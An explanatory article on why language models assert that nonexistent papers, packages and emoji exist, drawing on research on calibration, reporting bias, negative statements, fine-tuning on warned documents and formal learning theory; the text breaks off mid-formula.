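# Why language models assert that nonexistent things exist, and what missing negative examples have to do with it

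## What it means for a language model to invent something

A large language model is a computer program that generates text, and assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on one. These models sometimes assert that nonexistent things exist, such as a seahorse emoji or a made-up software package, journal article or court case. The false reply is usually as fluent, specific and confident as a correct one. Researchers call this "hallucination", a word that also covers other kinds of false output. One possible explanation is that the training text contains many examples of real things, such as articles and packages, but rarely mentions that a particular thing doesn't exist.

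### How a model produces text

A model takes in and produces text as tokens, each of which may be a whole word, a piece of a word or part of an emoji. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "DEEPSEEK", which a model may receive as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program then picks one, which is called sampling, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls the sampling. At temperature 0 the program always picks the most probable token, while at temperature 1 it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. The same procedure produces both real and nonexistent titles. Unless a developer has attached a search tool, no step involves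 checking a list of real things.

The probabilities come first from pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Pretraining adjusts the model so as to lower a quantity called the cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat{p}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[-\log \hat{p}(x)\right]$$

Here *p* is the distribution of the training text, *x* is a passage drawn from it, and *p̂(x)* is the probability that the model gives to that passage, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. With natural logarithms, a token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the loss, and a token to which it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6. The loss therefore falls when the model gives high probability to the tokens in the text, and it does not measure whether the text is true. Since the probabilities of all possible next tokens must sum to one, raising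 the probability of the token that appeared lowers the combined probability of the others, whether they would have made a false sentence or a true one that nobody wrote.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Post-training turns it into an assistant, partly by fine-tuning it on example dialogues and partly by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's outputs, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

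A model is calibrated when the probabilities it assigns match how often it is right. For example, an image classifier that is 80% confident on a set of pictures should get 80% of them right. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses this example and explains why pretraining should make a model calibrated. Suppose a model gives its favoured answers 70% probability on a set of questions, but those answers are right only 60% of the time. Shifting some probability to other answers would lower the loss, and training tends to find such easy improvements. In the paper's experiments on models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated. Post-training by reinforcement learning broke this calibration, as did having the model reason at length before answering.

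A perfectly calibrated model can still make false statements. If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, a model that gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365 is perfectly calibrated, but the date it samples will be wrong 364 times out of 365. The way to avoid the error is to abstain, which means declining to supply the fact, either by admitting ignorance or by doubting that the thing exists. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers of Kalai and colleagues' paper, compares two OpenAI models of that year on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. They had nearly the same share of correct answers, 24% for o4-mini and 22% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. But o4-mini abstained on 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% and got 26% wrong.

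### Wrong facts and nonexistent items

Kalai and colleagues define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood, and people who complain about hallucinations usually add that the model presents them as fact. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) instead defines a hallucination as fabricated text with little or no grounding in the training data. The two definitions mostly agree, but they differ on popular myths. The claim that people use only 10% of their brains is a hallucination under the first definition but not the second, because it is false but many people have written it down. Neither definition is meant to cover fiction that a user has requested. *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a survey of the field by Alansari and Luqman (2025), separates hallucination from creativity on roughly this basis, treating a story as deliberate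 and a hallucination as something that neither the designer nor the user intended.

Many hallucinations are wrong facts about real things. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three dates, all wrong. But Kalai has a birthday, so one of the 365 possible answers was correct. A nonexistent item is a specific thing (an emoji, a package, a paper, a legal case, a technical term) that somebody names or describes although it does not exist. A nonexistent paper has no correct author or date to retrieve, so a better memory for authors and dates would not help. The useful reply is to question whether the item exists. "I don't know who wrote it" would be a good answer about an obscure real paper, but here it doesn't correct the false assumption that the paper exists.

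Some classifications of hallucination already make this distinction. *HAD* (Xu, Hu et al., 2025), a project that trains models to detect false output, separates "fabricated entity" from "factual recall error", where the model gets a fact wrong because it failed to retrieve the correct one, and from "fictional attribution", where it invents a claim about something real.

The line between inventing something and getting a fact wrong about something real is not always clear. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, each gave a different wrong title. Each answer can be seen as a wrong fact about a real dissertation or as the name of a dissertation that doesn't exist.

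### One article, three errors

Suppose no journal has ever published an article called "Lunar Phase and Burrow Depth in Three Species of Estuarine Crab". A model can make three kinds of error about it, depending on what the user types.

If the user asks whether a nonexistent article is real, the model may answer "yes". This is false affirmation, and the entire error can be a single token.

If a user asks who wrote an article that doesn't exist, the model may give two surnames and a year. The user supplied the title, perhaps from a bad reference list, and the question assumes the article exists. We can call the model's reply "describing on assumption", because the model never states that the article exists, but its reply makes sense only if it does.

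A model may also name a nonexistent article that the user never mentioned. For example, it may include an invented title when asked for five papers on crab behaviour. In such unprompted naming, the model invents both the title and the claim that the article exists.

Models fail more often in some of these situations than in others. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built more than 60,000 names of nonexistent terms and entities by recombining pieces of real ones ("entermolecule chemistry", "Battle for Wagner"), and kept only those with no exact match in a corpus of 2.3 trillion tokens. They counted any reply that did not abstain as a hallucination. Across six open models of roughly 7 to 12 billion parameters, the hallucination rate was 16.2% when the models were asked whether the thing existed and 33.4% when they were asked what it meant. The second figure may be a little too high.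 For example, a model that took the generated term "levamisole dermatitis" literally, as a skin inflammation caused by the drug levamisole, would have given a fair reading of the phrase but still been counted as hallucinating. Even so, a gap of that size suggests that the form of the question matters a good deal, since the same models answered both kinds.

Agrawal and colleagues tested invented references in all three situations. They asked each model for five existing references on each of 200 computer science topics, which gave 1,000 titles per model, and labelled a title as hallucinated if an exact-match web search found nothing. Then they asked the same model whether each title existed and, in separate sessions, who had written it. A model could therefore invent a title, wrongly say that it existed, and list authors for it.

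The kinds of error also differ in what might prevent them. A sentence in the training text saying that the crab article doesn't exist would bear directly on the model's "yes". It is much harder to see how such sentences could prevent a model from naming a nonexistent paper unprompted, because the possible titles are practically endless and nobody writes denials of papers that nobody has imagined.

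### What "confidently" can mean

People who say that a model invents things confidently may mean that its wording is assertive, that it gave its answer a high probability, or that it gives the same answer every time. Each of these can be measured, and one can be present without the others.

Assertive wording is a statement without a hedge, or a high number when the user asks the model how sure it is. Token probability comes from the model's computations rather than from what it writes. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) takes the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, so that a long answer does not score lower just for its length. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) measures repetition as the share of samples that agree with the most common answer, so if seven out of ten samples give the same name, the score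 is 0.7.

In the birthday example, the model gave a different date in each of three attempts, every time without a hedge. A model can also express much more confidence in an answer than its token probabilities support. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested five small open models on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam on which they scored between 16% and 29%. The models' stated confidence was on average 25 to 60 percentage points higher than the probability they had assigned to the same answers. This overstatement did not appear consistently on easier tests, so it seems to occur mainly when the questions are too hard for the model.

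Token probability depends on the text that comes before the answer. Kim and Kang held the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the preceding text. The average score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. A claim that a model assigned "high probability" to a nonexistent package is therefore hard to interpret without the prompt.

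Repetition does not guarantee that an answer is true, either. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models the same trivia questions and drew three extra answers to each question. In four of one model's nine errors, and two of the other's eight, all three extra answers repeated the mistake. Seventeen errors are far too few to estimate how often this happens.

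When a model is asked about a nonexistent item several times, it matters which parts of its answer stay the same. In an illustration from Agrawal and colleagues, a model answers "yes" each time it is asked whether a certain survey of communication complexity exists. Asked who wrote it, the model names Gelles, Moitra and Sahai in some runs, and Rao and Yehudayoff in another. Repeated "yes" answers can easily agree by chance, since there are only two possible answers. Lists of authors are much less likely to agree by chance, so the disagreement about who wrote the survey is more informative than the agreement that it exists.

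### Two senses of "negative example"

The claim that models lack negative examples can mean two quite different things, and arguments about it go astray when people switch between them.

A nonexistence statement is a true sentence saying that something does not exist, such as "there is no such package". It can appear in a librarian's reply, a correction notice, or an answer on a programming forum. Pretraining raises its probability, as it does for any other passage. Training on "no journal has published an article called X", for example, raises the probability of the words of X coming after "an article called". Whether the model also becomes less likely to cite X depends on how it generalises from the sentence, which the loss formula alone does not determine.

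A labelled error is a false string that reaches the learner with a mark saying that it is false. Kalai and colleagues list "Mia Holdner's birthday is 4/1" and "I don't know Zdan's birthday" as valid examples, and "There are 3 L's in SPELL" and a wrong birthday for Colin Merivale as errors. The sentence about Zdan counts as a positive example because it is valid, even though it sounds negative. The Merivale sentence is a negative example because it has a minus sign attached, which has to come from a source such as an annotator or a program that checks names against a catalogue. Ordinary text comes without such marks. If a blogger writes "the reference above is fake", a person takes that as a label on the reference, but in next-token prediction it is just five more words to predict.

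According to OpenAI's summary, the model sees "only positive examples of fluent language" in pretraining. Pretraining by definition includes no labelled errors, but its text can include statements that something does not exist. How many such statements there are, and which things they cover, is an empirical question. Post-training can also supply negative examples, since a grader who gives an invented title a low score has in effect labelled it an error. Anyone who blames missing negative examples for a finished assistant's behaviour therefore has to explain why post-training did not supply enough of them.

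It is unclear whether the lack of negative examples is the main reason models invent things. OpenAI's summary says that telling valid statements from invalid ones is "doubly hard" without labelled errors, but that some errors would remain even with them, because certain facts follow no pattern that a learner could pick up. A model may also invent things because it extends a category past its real members, treats an unfamiliar name as a familiar one, or learned in post-training that any answer scores better than none. If missing negatives were the main cause, supplying them should sharply reduce inventions, including inventions that the added examples never mention. If a model stopped inventing things when only its incentive to answer had changed, that would be evidence against missing negatives as the main cause.

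Agrawal and colleagues offer early evidence for the rival explanations. The models they tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, often gave inconsistent authors for invented references and often named the correct authors for real ones. The models apparently already had information that distinguished real references from invented ones, yet they still produced the invented titles. The researchers concluded that changing how models generate text could certainly help, but that it was less clear whether training had to change at all.

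## What training text says about things that do not exist

A biologist who reviews the research on estuarine crabs lists the articles she has read. She does not add that nobody has published "Lunar Phase and Burrow Depth in Three Species of Estuarine Crab". Other writers also leave out such statements, so they are probably rare in training text. But a title's absence from the literature is still evidence. A specialist who had never come across the crab title would doubt it for that reason alone, and a language model could in principle do the same.

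### Why people leave nonexistence unsaid

How often people write about something can differ greatly from how common it is. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, call this mismatch reporting bias. They measured it with counts from about a trillion words of web text and with Knext, a program that extracts general claims from sentences. Knext extracted the claim that people can have eyes from 934,721 passages, but the claim that people can have spleens from only 1,568. In the web text, "murdered" appeared about 2.8 million times and "hugged" about 610,000 times. "Was late" appeared about 15 times as often as "was on time".

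Gordon and Van Durme explain the bias partly by the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, which holds that speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more. People therefore mention that a man has one leg but not that he has two. They also prefer to write about what interests them, so murders appear in text more often than hugs.

The paper does not discuss statements about existence, but its reasoning applies to them too. Readers expect that most strings of words are not the name of an article, so a writer gains nothing by saying so. A denial becomes worth writing when somebody thought the thing was real. Gordon and Van Durme point out that "The tree had no branches" implies that trees usually have them. Similarly, "there is no such package" on a programming forum usually means that somebody looked for the package. Statements of nonexistence should therefore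 mostly be about things that people suppose exist, and should leave out almost everything else that a model could invent.

### What a missing entry means

Database designers face a related problem in deciding what a missing statement means. Under the closed-world assumption, any statement missing from the database is false, while under the open-world assumption its truth is unknown. *Negative Statements Considered Useful* (Arnaout, Razniewski and colleagues, 2020) describes the open-world assumption as the standard for knowledge bases, which are large stores of facts such as Wikidata. It also describes a compromise, the local closed-world assumption, which treats a missing statement as false only for certain classes or properties.

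The closed-world assumption is correct for a complete list, such as a journal's own index. If the crab article is not in the index, the journal did not publish it. The assumption fails for the biologist's reading list and for most knowledge bases. *UnCommonSense* (2022), which describes a method for finding negative statements about everyday concepts, warns that treating every absent statement as false would produce many false denials. It would also produce very many true but useless ones, such as "printers are not baked in ovens."

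Knowledge bases therefore contain few negative statements. *Machine Knowledge* (2020), a survey of how people build them, describes their design philosophy as storing only positive statements. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) reports that negative statements make up less than 2% of one of the few knowledge bases that include them, and that many are uninformative, such as that trees cannot walk. Wikidata has a "no value" entry, which can record, for example, that a king had no children. But the entry attaches to a subject that the database already lists, so it offers no natural way to record that an article does not exist.

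Researchers in this field want to add a small number of useful negative statements. *Machine Knowledge* points out that a question-answering system may rank a spurious answer highly when the correct answer is that there is none. An explicit negative statement could prevent this error. The same reasoning applies to language models.

### Negative evidence in the loss

A model trained on true text still gets some negative evidence, because the cross-entropy loss lowers the probability of tokens that could have appeared but did not.

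At each position in the text, the model computes a score *zᵢ* for every token *i* and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the token that actually comes next is *y*, the loss at that position is −log *p̂ᵧ*, which equals −*zᵧ* + log Σⱼ *e^{zⱼ}*. Differentiating with respect to each score gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i} = \hat{p}_i - \mathbb{1}[i = y]$$

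where the last term is 1 for the observed token and 0 for all the others. Training moves the scores in the opposite direction to this gradient.

Suppose a model is given the text "The museum's departments are botany, geology and" and assigns probabilities of 0.6 to "zoology", 0.3 to "history" and 0.1 to "astrology" as the next word. If the next word is "zoology", the gradients of the loss with respect to the three scores are −0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. The update raises the score of "zoology" and lowers the other two. It lowers "history" more than "astrology" because "history" had the higher probability. The text thus provides evidence against an astrology department, although nobody has denied that there is one.

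Over many occurrences of the same context, the average gradient for a token is *p̂ᵢ* − *qᵢ*, where *p̂ᵢ* is the model's probability for the token and *qᵢ* is the share of occurrences in which it came next. The average gradient is zero when the two match. If a token never appears in that context, *qᵢ* is zero, so every occurrence of the context lowers the token's probability further, though by less as the probability shrinks.

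The model gets this evidence only at positions in the training text. The museum sentence provides evidence about astrology departments because "astrology" could have come next. If no writer lists the museum's departments, the model gets no such evidence about them.

The crab title is harder because it consists of many tokens that all appear in real titles. When the biologist cites a real article, the loss lowers the probability of every other opening word at that point, including "Lunar", but also including the opening words of all the real articles she could have cited there instead. A real title is made more probable only where somebody cites it, and an obscure one may be cited in only one place. The phrase "Lunar Phase and Burrow" may never appear in the training text, in which case the model's probabilities for the next token come entirely from what it has learned about similar titles.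 Because the model uses the same weights everywhere, an update in one context changes its predictions in others, but the formula does not guarantee that these changes will help the model distinguish real titles from invented ones. Whether any learner could do so from true examples alone is a separate mathematical question.

An older experiment shows that language models can still give considerable probability to nonsense despite this implicit evidence. In *Detecting and Exorcising Statistical Demons from Language Models*, Wick, Silverstein and colleagues (2020) built what they called anti-models of negative data. They fitted a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, to ordinary English and used it to generate text. One result begins "the organization 's desire for pork tends to lock in business". Each short stretch is plausible, but the sentence makes no sense. They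 tested neural language models trained only on real text and found that larger models, and those trained on more data, were better at predicting both the real sentences and the nonsense. Larger versions of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, also predicted the nonsense better than smaller ones. Longer training had the same effect at first, although in the largest network they trained themselves, the effect began to reverse slightly after about 15 passes through the data.

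A model that improves at English should find anything resembling English easier to predict, and it may still strongly prefer the real sentences, so the result is less damning than it may sound. The experiment also tested grammar, not whether things exist. But an invented title is much like the trigram sentences, because its parts are all familiar and only their combination is wrong.

### How much silence is worth

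How strongly should a reader doubt something that she has never seen anyone mention? It depends on how often people would have mentioned it if it existed. Let *π* be the probability that the item exists before the reader checks the text, and let *λ* be the number of mentions she would expect if it does. If mentions occur independently, the chance of seeing none of a real item is *e*^(−*λ*). If nobody ever mentions nonexistent items, Bayes' theorem gives

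$$P(\text{exists} \mid \text{no mentions}) = \frac{\pi e^{-\lambda}}{\pi e^{-\lambda} + (1 - \pi)}$$

Suppose the starting probability that an item exists is 0.8, a value chosen only for illustration, and the text never mentions the item. With 5 expected mentions, *e*^(−5) is about 0.0067, and the probability that the item exists falls to about 0.03. With 0.5 expected mentions, *e*^(−0.5) is about 0.61, and the probability falls only to about 0.71. The probability falls to one half at about 1.4 expected mentions.

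A lack of mentions would therefore be nearly conclusive evidence against the existence of a country's supposed capital, but very weak evidence against that of an obscure journal article. The assumptions also usually overstate this evidence, because people copy from one another. If the 5 expected mentions come from a single expected source whose text appears five times, the chance of seeing none is *e*^(−1), and the probability that the thing exists falls only to about 0.60.

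People mention some real things far more often than others. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in the pretraining text of OLMo-2-13B, an open model. A few, such as the United States and France, appeared very often, and the vast majority appeared far less. If countries vary this much, articles and software packages surely vary more, and many real ones must have few or no mentions. To infer from a lack of mentions that something doesn't exist, a model would have to estimate how much people would have written about it if it did, without any information about it.

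### Whether models use silence

Models seem to carry some information about which names were in their training text. In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) tested Pythia, a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia was trained only on a public corpus called The Pile, so the researchers could count how often a name appeared in the training text. They took the names of real people, companies and products from Wikipedia and had another model invent similar-sounding ones. Across eight types of fact, the median count ranged from 112 to 1,989 for real names and from 0 to 2 for invented ones. If a real name would be expected to appear over a hundred times, its absence should be overwhelming evidence that the thing it names does not exist.

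They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, to tell the real names from the invented ones. Its score was the chance that it ranked a random real name above a random invented one, so guessing would score 0.5. The score exceeded 0.9 for models above 2 billion parameters. Yet when the models completed sentences such as "Allan Peiper was born in", they strongly preferred a specific place whether the name was real or invented, even when the researchers offered a correct but vaguer alternative such as "his hometown".

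A language model generated all the invented names, so the probe might partly detect what machine-made names look like rather than their absence from the corpus. The completions are also to be expected from base models. In ordinary writing, "was born in" usually comes before a place, and a model can predict one without representing whether the person exists.

Jung and Gonen tested assistants instead, using invented terms that had no match in 2.3 trillion tokens of text. Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters, failed to abstain 73.3% of the time, while Llama 3.1, with 8 billion, failed only 7.3% of the time. These models were trained on other text, which could have included some of the names, but differences in post-training are a more likely explanation for a tenfold gap on the same names. The models that abstained most on invented names also tended to abstain more on real ones, so part of Llama's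 advantage may be general caution rather than a better ability to infer that something doesn't exist because its name is missing from the training text.

Jung and Gonen also conclude that researchers can use invented names as a stand-in for rare real ones when studying how models behave. The Bayesian calculation gives a reason to expect this. If a real term would be mentioned only 0.5 times on average in a corpus of that size, its absence is almost no evidence that it doesn't exist, and even an ideal reader could not reliably distinguish it from an invented term by counting mentions.

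### Training on text that says a thing is not real

Developers could add to the training text statements that certain things do not exist, but this helps only if a model learns the denial and not just the words in it. Several researchers have tested a version of this by fine-tuning models on documents that describe something false and warn that it is false.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, had a language model write 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, such as news articles and textbook passages, in support of each false claim. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The claims ranged from plausible (a golfer refused to join a rival tour) to egregious (gravity follows an inverse cube law). In one version, every document opened with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another,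 the notice also identified the false parts.

Both notices weakened the model's belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. Models shown the documents and asked whether they were trustworthy easily recognised that they were false, so poor reading comprehension does not explain the result. Invented articles and packages are more like the plausible claims, since a model usually knows nothing that contradicts them.

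In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) tested invented people and things directly. He fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model, by training a small set of added weights on documents about four kinds of subject. Some runs used the plain documents, and others added text before and after them saying that the content was untrue. He then asked the model about each subject and counted the answers that treated the content as false. An answer that invented opening hours for a nonexistent dentist counted as treating the content as true.

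| Subject of the documents | Treated as false after plain documents | Treated as false after marked documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ed Sheeran winning the 2024 Olympic 100 metres | 22% | 22% |
| An invented dentist in Portland | 30% | 0% |
| 24 invented novelists | 1% | 1% |
| 50 invented things from 50 fields | 7% | 12% |

The warnings made almost no difference. The dentist result suggests they did harm, but the 30% has a margin of error of 20 points, so the size of that effect is very uncertain. These runs used a single small model, and its base version also graded the answers for the novelists and the 50 invented things. The results do agree with those of Slocum and colleagues, who used a model almost nine times as large.

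The loss helps explain why a warning can have so little effect. The model learns to predict the claim in documents that begin with the warning, either by making the claim more likely only after such a warning or by making it more likely everywhere. Both solutions reduce the loss on these documents, and nothing in the training set penalises the second, because it contains no documents about the same dentist in which the claim could have appeared but did not. Penman suggests that the warning may also have little effect because it takes up far fewer tokens than the story it accompanies.

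Other ways of presenting the same falsehoods did teach models not to believe them. Slocum and colleagues replaced the documents with chats that each began with an instruction to pretend a set of false claims was true. When they removed the instruction after training, the model no longer believed the claims. They suggest the model had learned the claims as part of a role. The chat format seems to have mattered, since a similar instruction at the top of ordinary documents worked only partly.

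Penman's own method, Goggles, uses a separate trained module that alters the gradients while the model learns from documents that carry no warnings. A model trained this way treated the content as false in 76% of answers about the dentist, 89% about the novelists and 94% about the 50 invented things. Penman also trained the model to match answers that described the dentist as fictional, and it then treated the dentist as fictional every time. A small model can therefore store the details of an invented thing together with the fact that it is invented, but ordinary next-token training on a story with a warning attached doesn't reliably teach it to do so.

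The wording of the denial may also matter. In informal fine-tuning runs posted on the forum LessWrong, gabeorosan found that flatly stating that a document was false did little to reduce models' belief in it. Belief fell significantly when the text attributed the document to a known fiction author or had a credible expert call it false. This is weak evidence from one person's experiments, but it is plausible that models learn more from denials that resemble those in ordinary text.

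A model may also represent a negation correctly and still answer badly. *Represented but misread* (2026) examined how models judge negated statements in a prompt. In the base versions of two open models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, a probe separated the true statements from the false ones perfectly. But OLMo 2's answers separated them only weakly, and Apertus tended to rank the false statements above the true ones. Post-training corrected the answers. The base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already judged the negated statements perfectly. The results on false documents suggest that judging a negation in a prompt is easier than learning from one in training.

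A forum reply saying that a package does not exist is not much like any of these training documents. The reply is short, so the denial makes up much of it, and it does not go on to describe the package's features for 500 tokens. Models may well learn more from such replies than from a long story with a warning. But very few such replies exist about any one item. Slocum and colleagues typically needed between 2,000 and 10,000 documents to implant a false claim, and hardly any nonexistent package has attracted that many denials. Penman used only a paragraph and five paraphrases for each of his novelists, but he trained on them at ten times the learning rate of his longer runs.

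## What can be learned from true examples alone

Suppose a learner had unlimited time to study an endless supply of true statements, with no denials or labelled errors. Mathematicians have shown that it could always learn to produce new true statements, but usually couldn't learn exactly which statements are true. Other results estimate how often a model trained on finite data should make errors.

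### Why true examples cannot expose a rule that is too broad

In 1967 E. Mark Gold described a game in which a learner tries to work out a language from examples. A "language" here is any set of strings, such as all grammatical sentences or the titles of all real articles. An adversary secretly picks one language, *K*, from a list of candidates that the learner knows. It then shows the learner strings from *K* one at a time, in any order and with repeats allowed, but it must eventually show every string in *K*. After each string the learner guesses which candidate is *K*, and nobody tells it whether it is right. The learner identifies *K* "in the limit" if its guess becomes correct after finitely many steps and stays correct.

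If the learner's guess leaves out a string in *K*, the adversary will eventually show that string and expose the mistake. But if the guess contains all of *K* plus some extra strings, every example will fit it. For example, if the guess includes every real article plus the nonexistent crab article, no real citation will ever contradict it.

A learner can sometimes avoid this problem by starting with a narrow guess. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) gives an example with two candidates, the set of all strings and the set of even-length strings. The learner guesses the even-length set until it sees an odd-length string, then switches. It will eventually settle on the right set, but no fixed number of examples guarantees a correct guess, because the adversary can show even-length strings for as long as it likes before the first odd-length one.

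Narrow guesses do not work for every list. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show this with sets of integers. A simplified version of their proof needs only two kinds of candidate: the set of all integers, and every set of the form "all integers from −*s* upwards". The adversary shows 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "from 0 upwards". The learner must eventually guess this, or the adversary could continue forever and the learner would fail to identify that set. The adversary then shows −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "from −1 upwards", then shows −2, and so on. Every integer eventually appears, so *K* is the set of all integers, yet the learner has guessed a narrower set infinitely often. A learner that settled on "all integers" would fail if the true set started at −5, because no true example would contradict its guess.

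In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which lists of candidates a learner can identify. Each language *Lᵢ* on the list must have a "tell-tale", which is a finite set *Tᵢ* of its strings such that

$$\text{no } j \text{ satisfies } \; T_i \subseteq L_j \subsetneq L_i$$

In words, no candidate that contains the tell-tale is narrower than *Lᵢ*. Once the learner has seen the tell-tale, it can guess *Lᵢ* without the risk that a narrower candidate is the right one. In the even-length example, any string of odd length is a tell-tale for the set of all strings. In the second example, the set of all integers has no tell-tale, because any finite set of integers has a smallest member, and the candidate "all integers from that member upwards" contains the finite set but is narrower.

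Some cognitive scientists have applied this reasoning to children. They argue that if children get no negative information about their language, they must be born with something that stops them from learning a language that is too broad. Johnson (2004) notes that people disagree about exactly what Gold's theorem shows.

### Producing new strings without identifying the language

Kleinberg and Mullainathan had the learner output one string after each example instead of naming *K*. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, every output belongs to *K* and has not yet appeared among the examples. They proved that a single algorithm can do this for every countable list of candidates (one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), including lists on which identification is impossible.

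In the integer example, the learner can output the number after the largest one it has seen. That number belongs to *K* whether *K* contains all the integers or only those from −5 upwards, so the learner never has to determine which.

The theorem assumes that *K* is on the list and that the examples contain no errors. Every candidate must also be infinite, because otherwise the learner could run out of new strings. The learner can check whether a string belongs to any given candidate, but it cannot ask whether the string belongs to *K*. The theorem does not bound the computing time or, for infinite lists, the number of examples needed.

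*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) briefly describes the general algorithm. After each example, the algorithm builds a chain of candidate languages, each of which contains all the examples so far and is a subset of the one before it. It then outputs a new string from a language far along the chain. After enough examples, the target language *K* is always in the chain, and every language after it is a subset of *K*, so strings from those languages are valid.

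The drawback is that the algorithm may restrict its output to an ever smaller part of *K*. A language model that behaved this way would answer every request for papers on crab behaviour from a small set of safe titles, inventing none but leaving out most of the literature.

### Covering everything without inventing anything

Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether a learner could avoid invalid strings without losing this breadth. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved that for most lists of candidates it cannot. They assume that the examples are drawn independently from a distribution that produces only strings in *K*, each with some probability. A learner is consistent if, as the training set grows, the chance that it can output anything outside *K* or anything already in its training data falls to zero. It has breadth if the chance that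 it can output every unseen string in *K* rises to one. The impossibility holds for a large class of generators, including next-token predictors.

If the learner also receives strings labelled as outside *K*, it can achieve both goals together for every countable list. This supports the idea that labelled errors matter, because the task is impossible without them.

But both requirements are very strict. A model that invented one article in a billion answers would count as inconsistent. Kalai and Vempala point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024) that any model that gives every string a positive probability, as language models commonly do, must hallucinate with some probability. The size of that probability is what matters in practice, but the impossibility result includes no estimate of it.

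### Detecting errors with and without labels

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, studied whether a separate program, the detector, could learn from true examples to check a model's output. They used a version of Gold's game. Let *G* be the set of strings that the model can produce. After each example from *K*, the detector gives a yes-or-no answer on whether all of *G* lies inside *K*, and it succeeds if its answers are all correct from some point on. As in Gold's game, *K* is on a countable list of candidates and the examples contain no errors. The detector can check whether any given string belongs to *G* or to any candidate, and it has unlimited computing power. The model receives no prompts.

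Karbasi and colleagues' first theorem is that such a detector exists for exactly those lists on which a learner can identify *K*. A learner that has identified *K* can act as a detector by comparing *K* with *G* string by string. Conversely, a learner that has a detector can identify *K* by running the detector on each candidate as if that candidate were the model. The examples eventually rule out every candidate that lacks a true string, and the detector rules out every candidate that contains a false one, so only *K* remains.

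In the second theorem, the detector receives every possible string, each labeled as belonging to *K* or not. Detection is then possible for every countable list. The detector checks whether the model can produce any string labeled "false". If the model can produce the crab citation, that citation's label will eventually appear, and the detector will find the error.

The second theorem is easy to prove because it assumes that somebody will eventually label every false string. Human graders will only ever see a tiny share of them. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector would need and whether it could cope with mistaken labels. They also present the result as theoretical support for training on human feedback, but the theorem only covers detecting whether a model ever hallucinates and doesn't show that a model can learn to stop.

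These theorems are also hard to use as explanations for invented articles or packages, because only finitely many real ones exist. If every candidate on the list is finite, each one is its own tell-tale, and a learner that always guesses exactly the strings it has seen will eventually be right without any labelled errors. But until it has seen every real article, it will wrongly treat the unseen ones as nonexistent, and no training corpus mentions every real article. The important question for such lists is therefore how much the learner has still not seen when training stops.

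### Facts that appear only once

The Good–Turing method, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, estimates how much a sample has missed. It does this by counting the items that appear only once. Suppose a reader has collected ten statements of people's birthdays: three about Einstein, two about each of two other people, and one about each of three more. Three of the ten statements are about someone who appears only once, so the estimated chance that the next statement will be about someone new is 3/10.

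Kalai and Vempala used this estimate to put a lower limit on how often a calibrated model hallucinates. They consider arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as that somebody called Alexa Wilkins ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. Suppose half of the statements of this kind in the training data appear exactly once. About half of those in future text should then be new, so about half of those a calibrated model produces should be new too. But nothing in the training data distinguishes the true new statements from the false ones. Vastly more combinations of people, foods and restaurants are false than true, so almost all of the model's new statements will be false.

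Their simplest result is that, with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\geq\; \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

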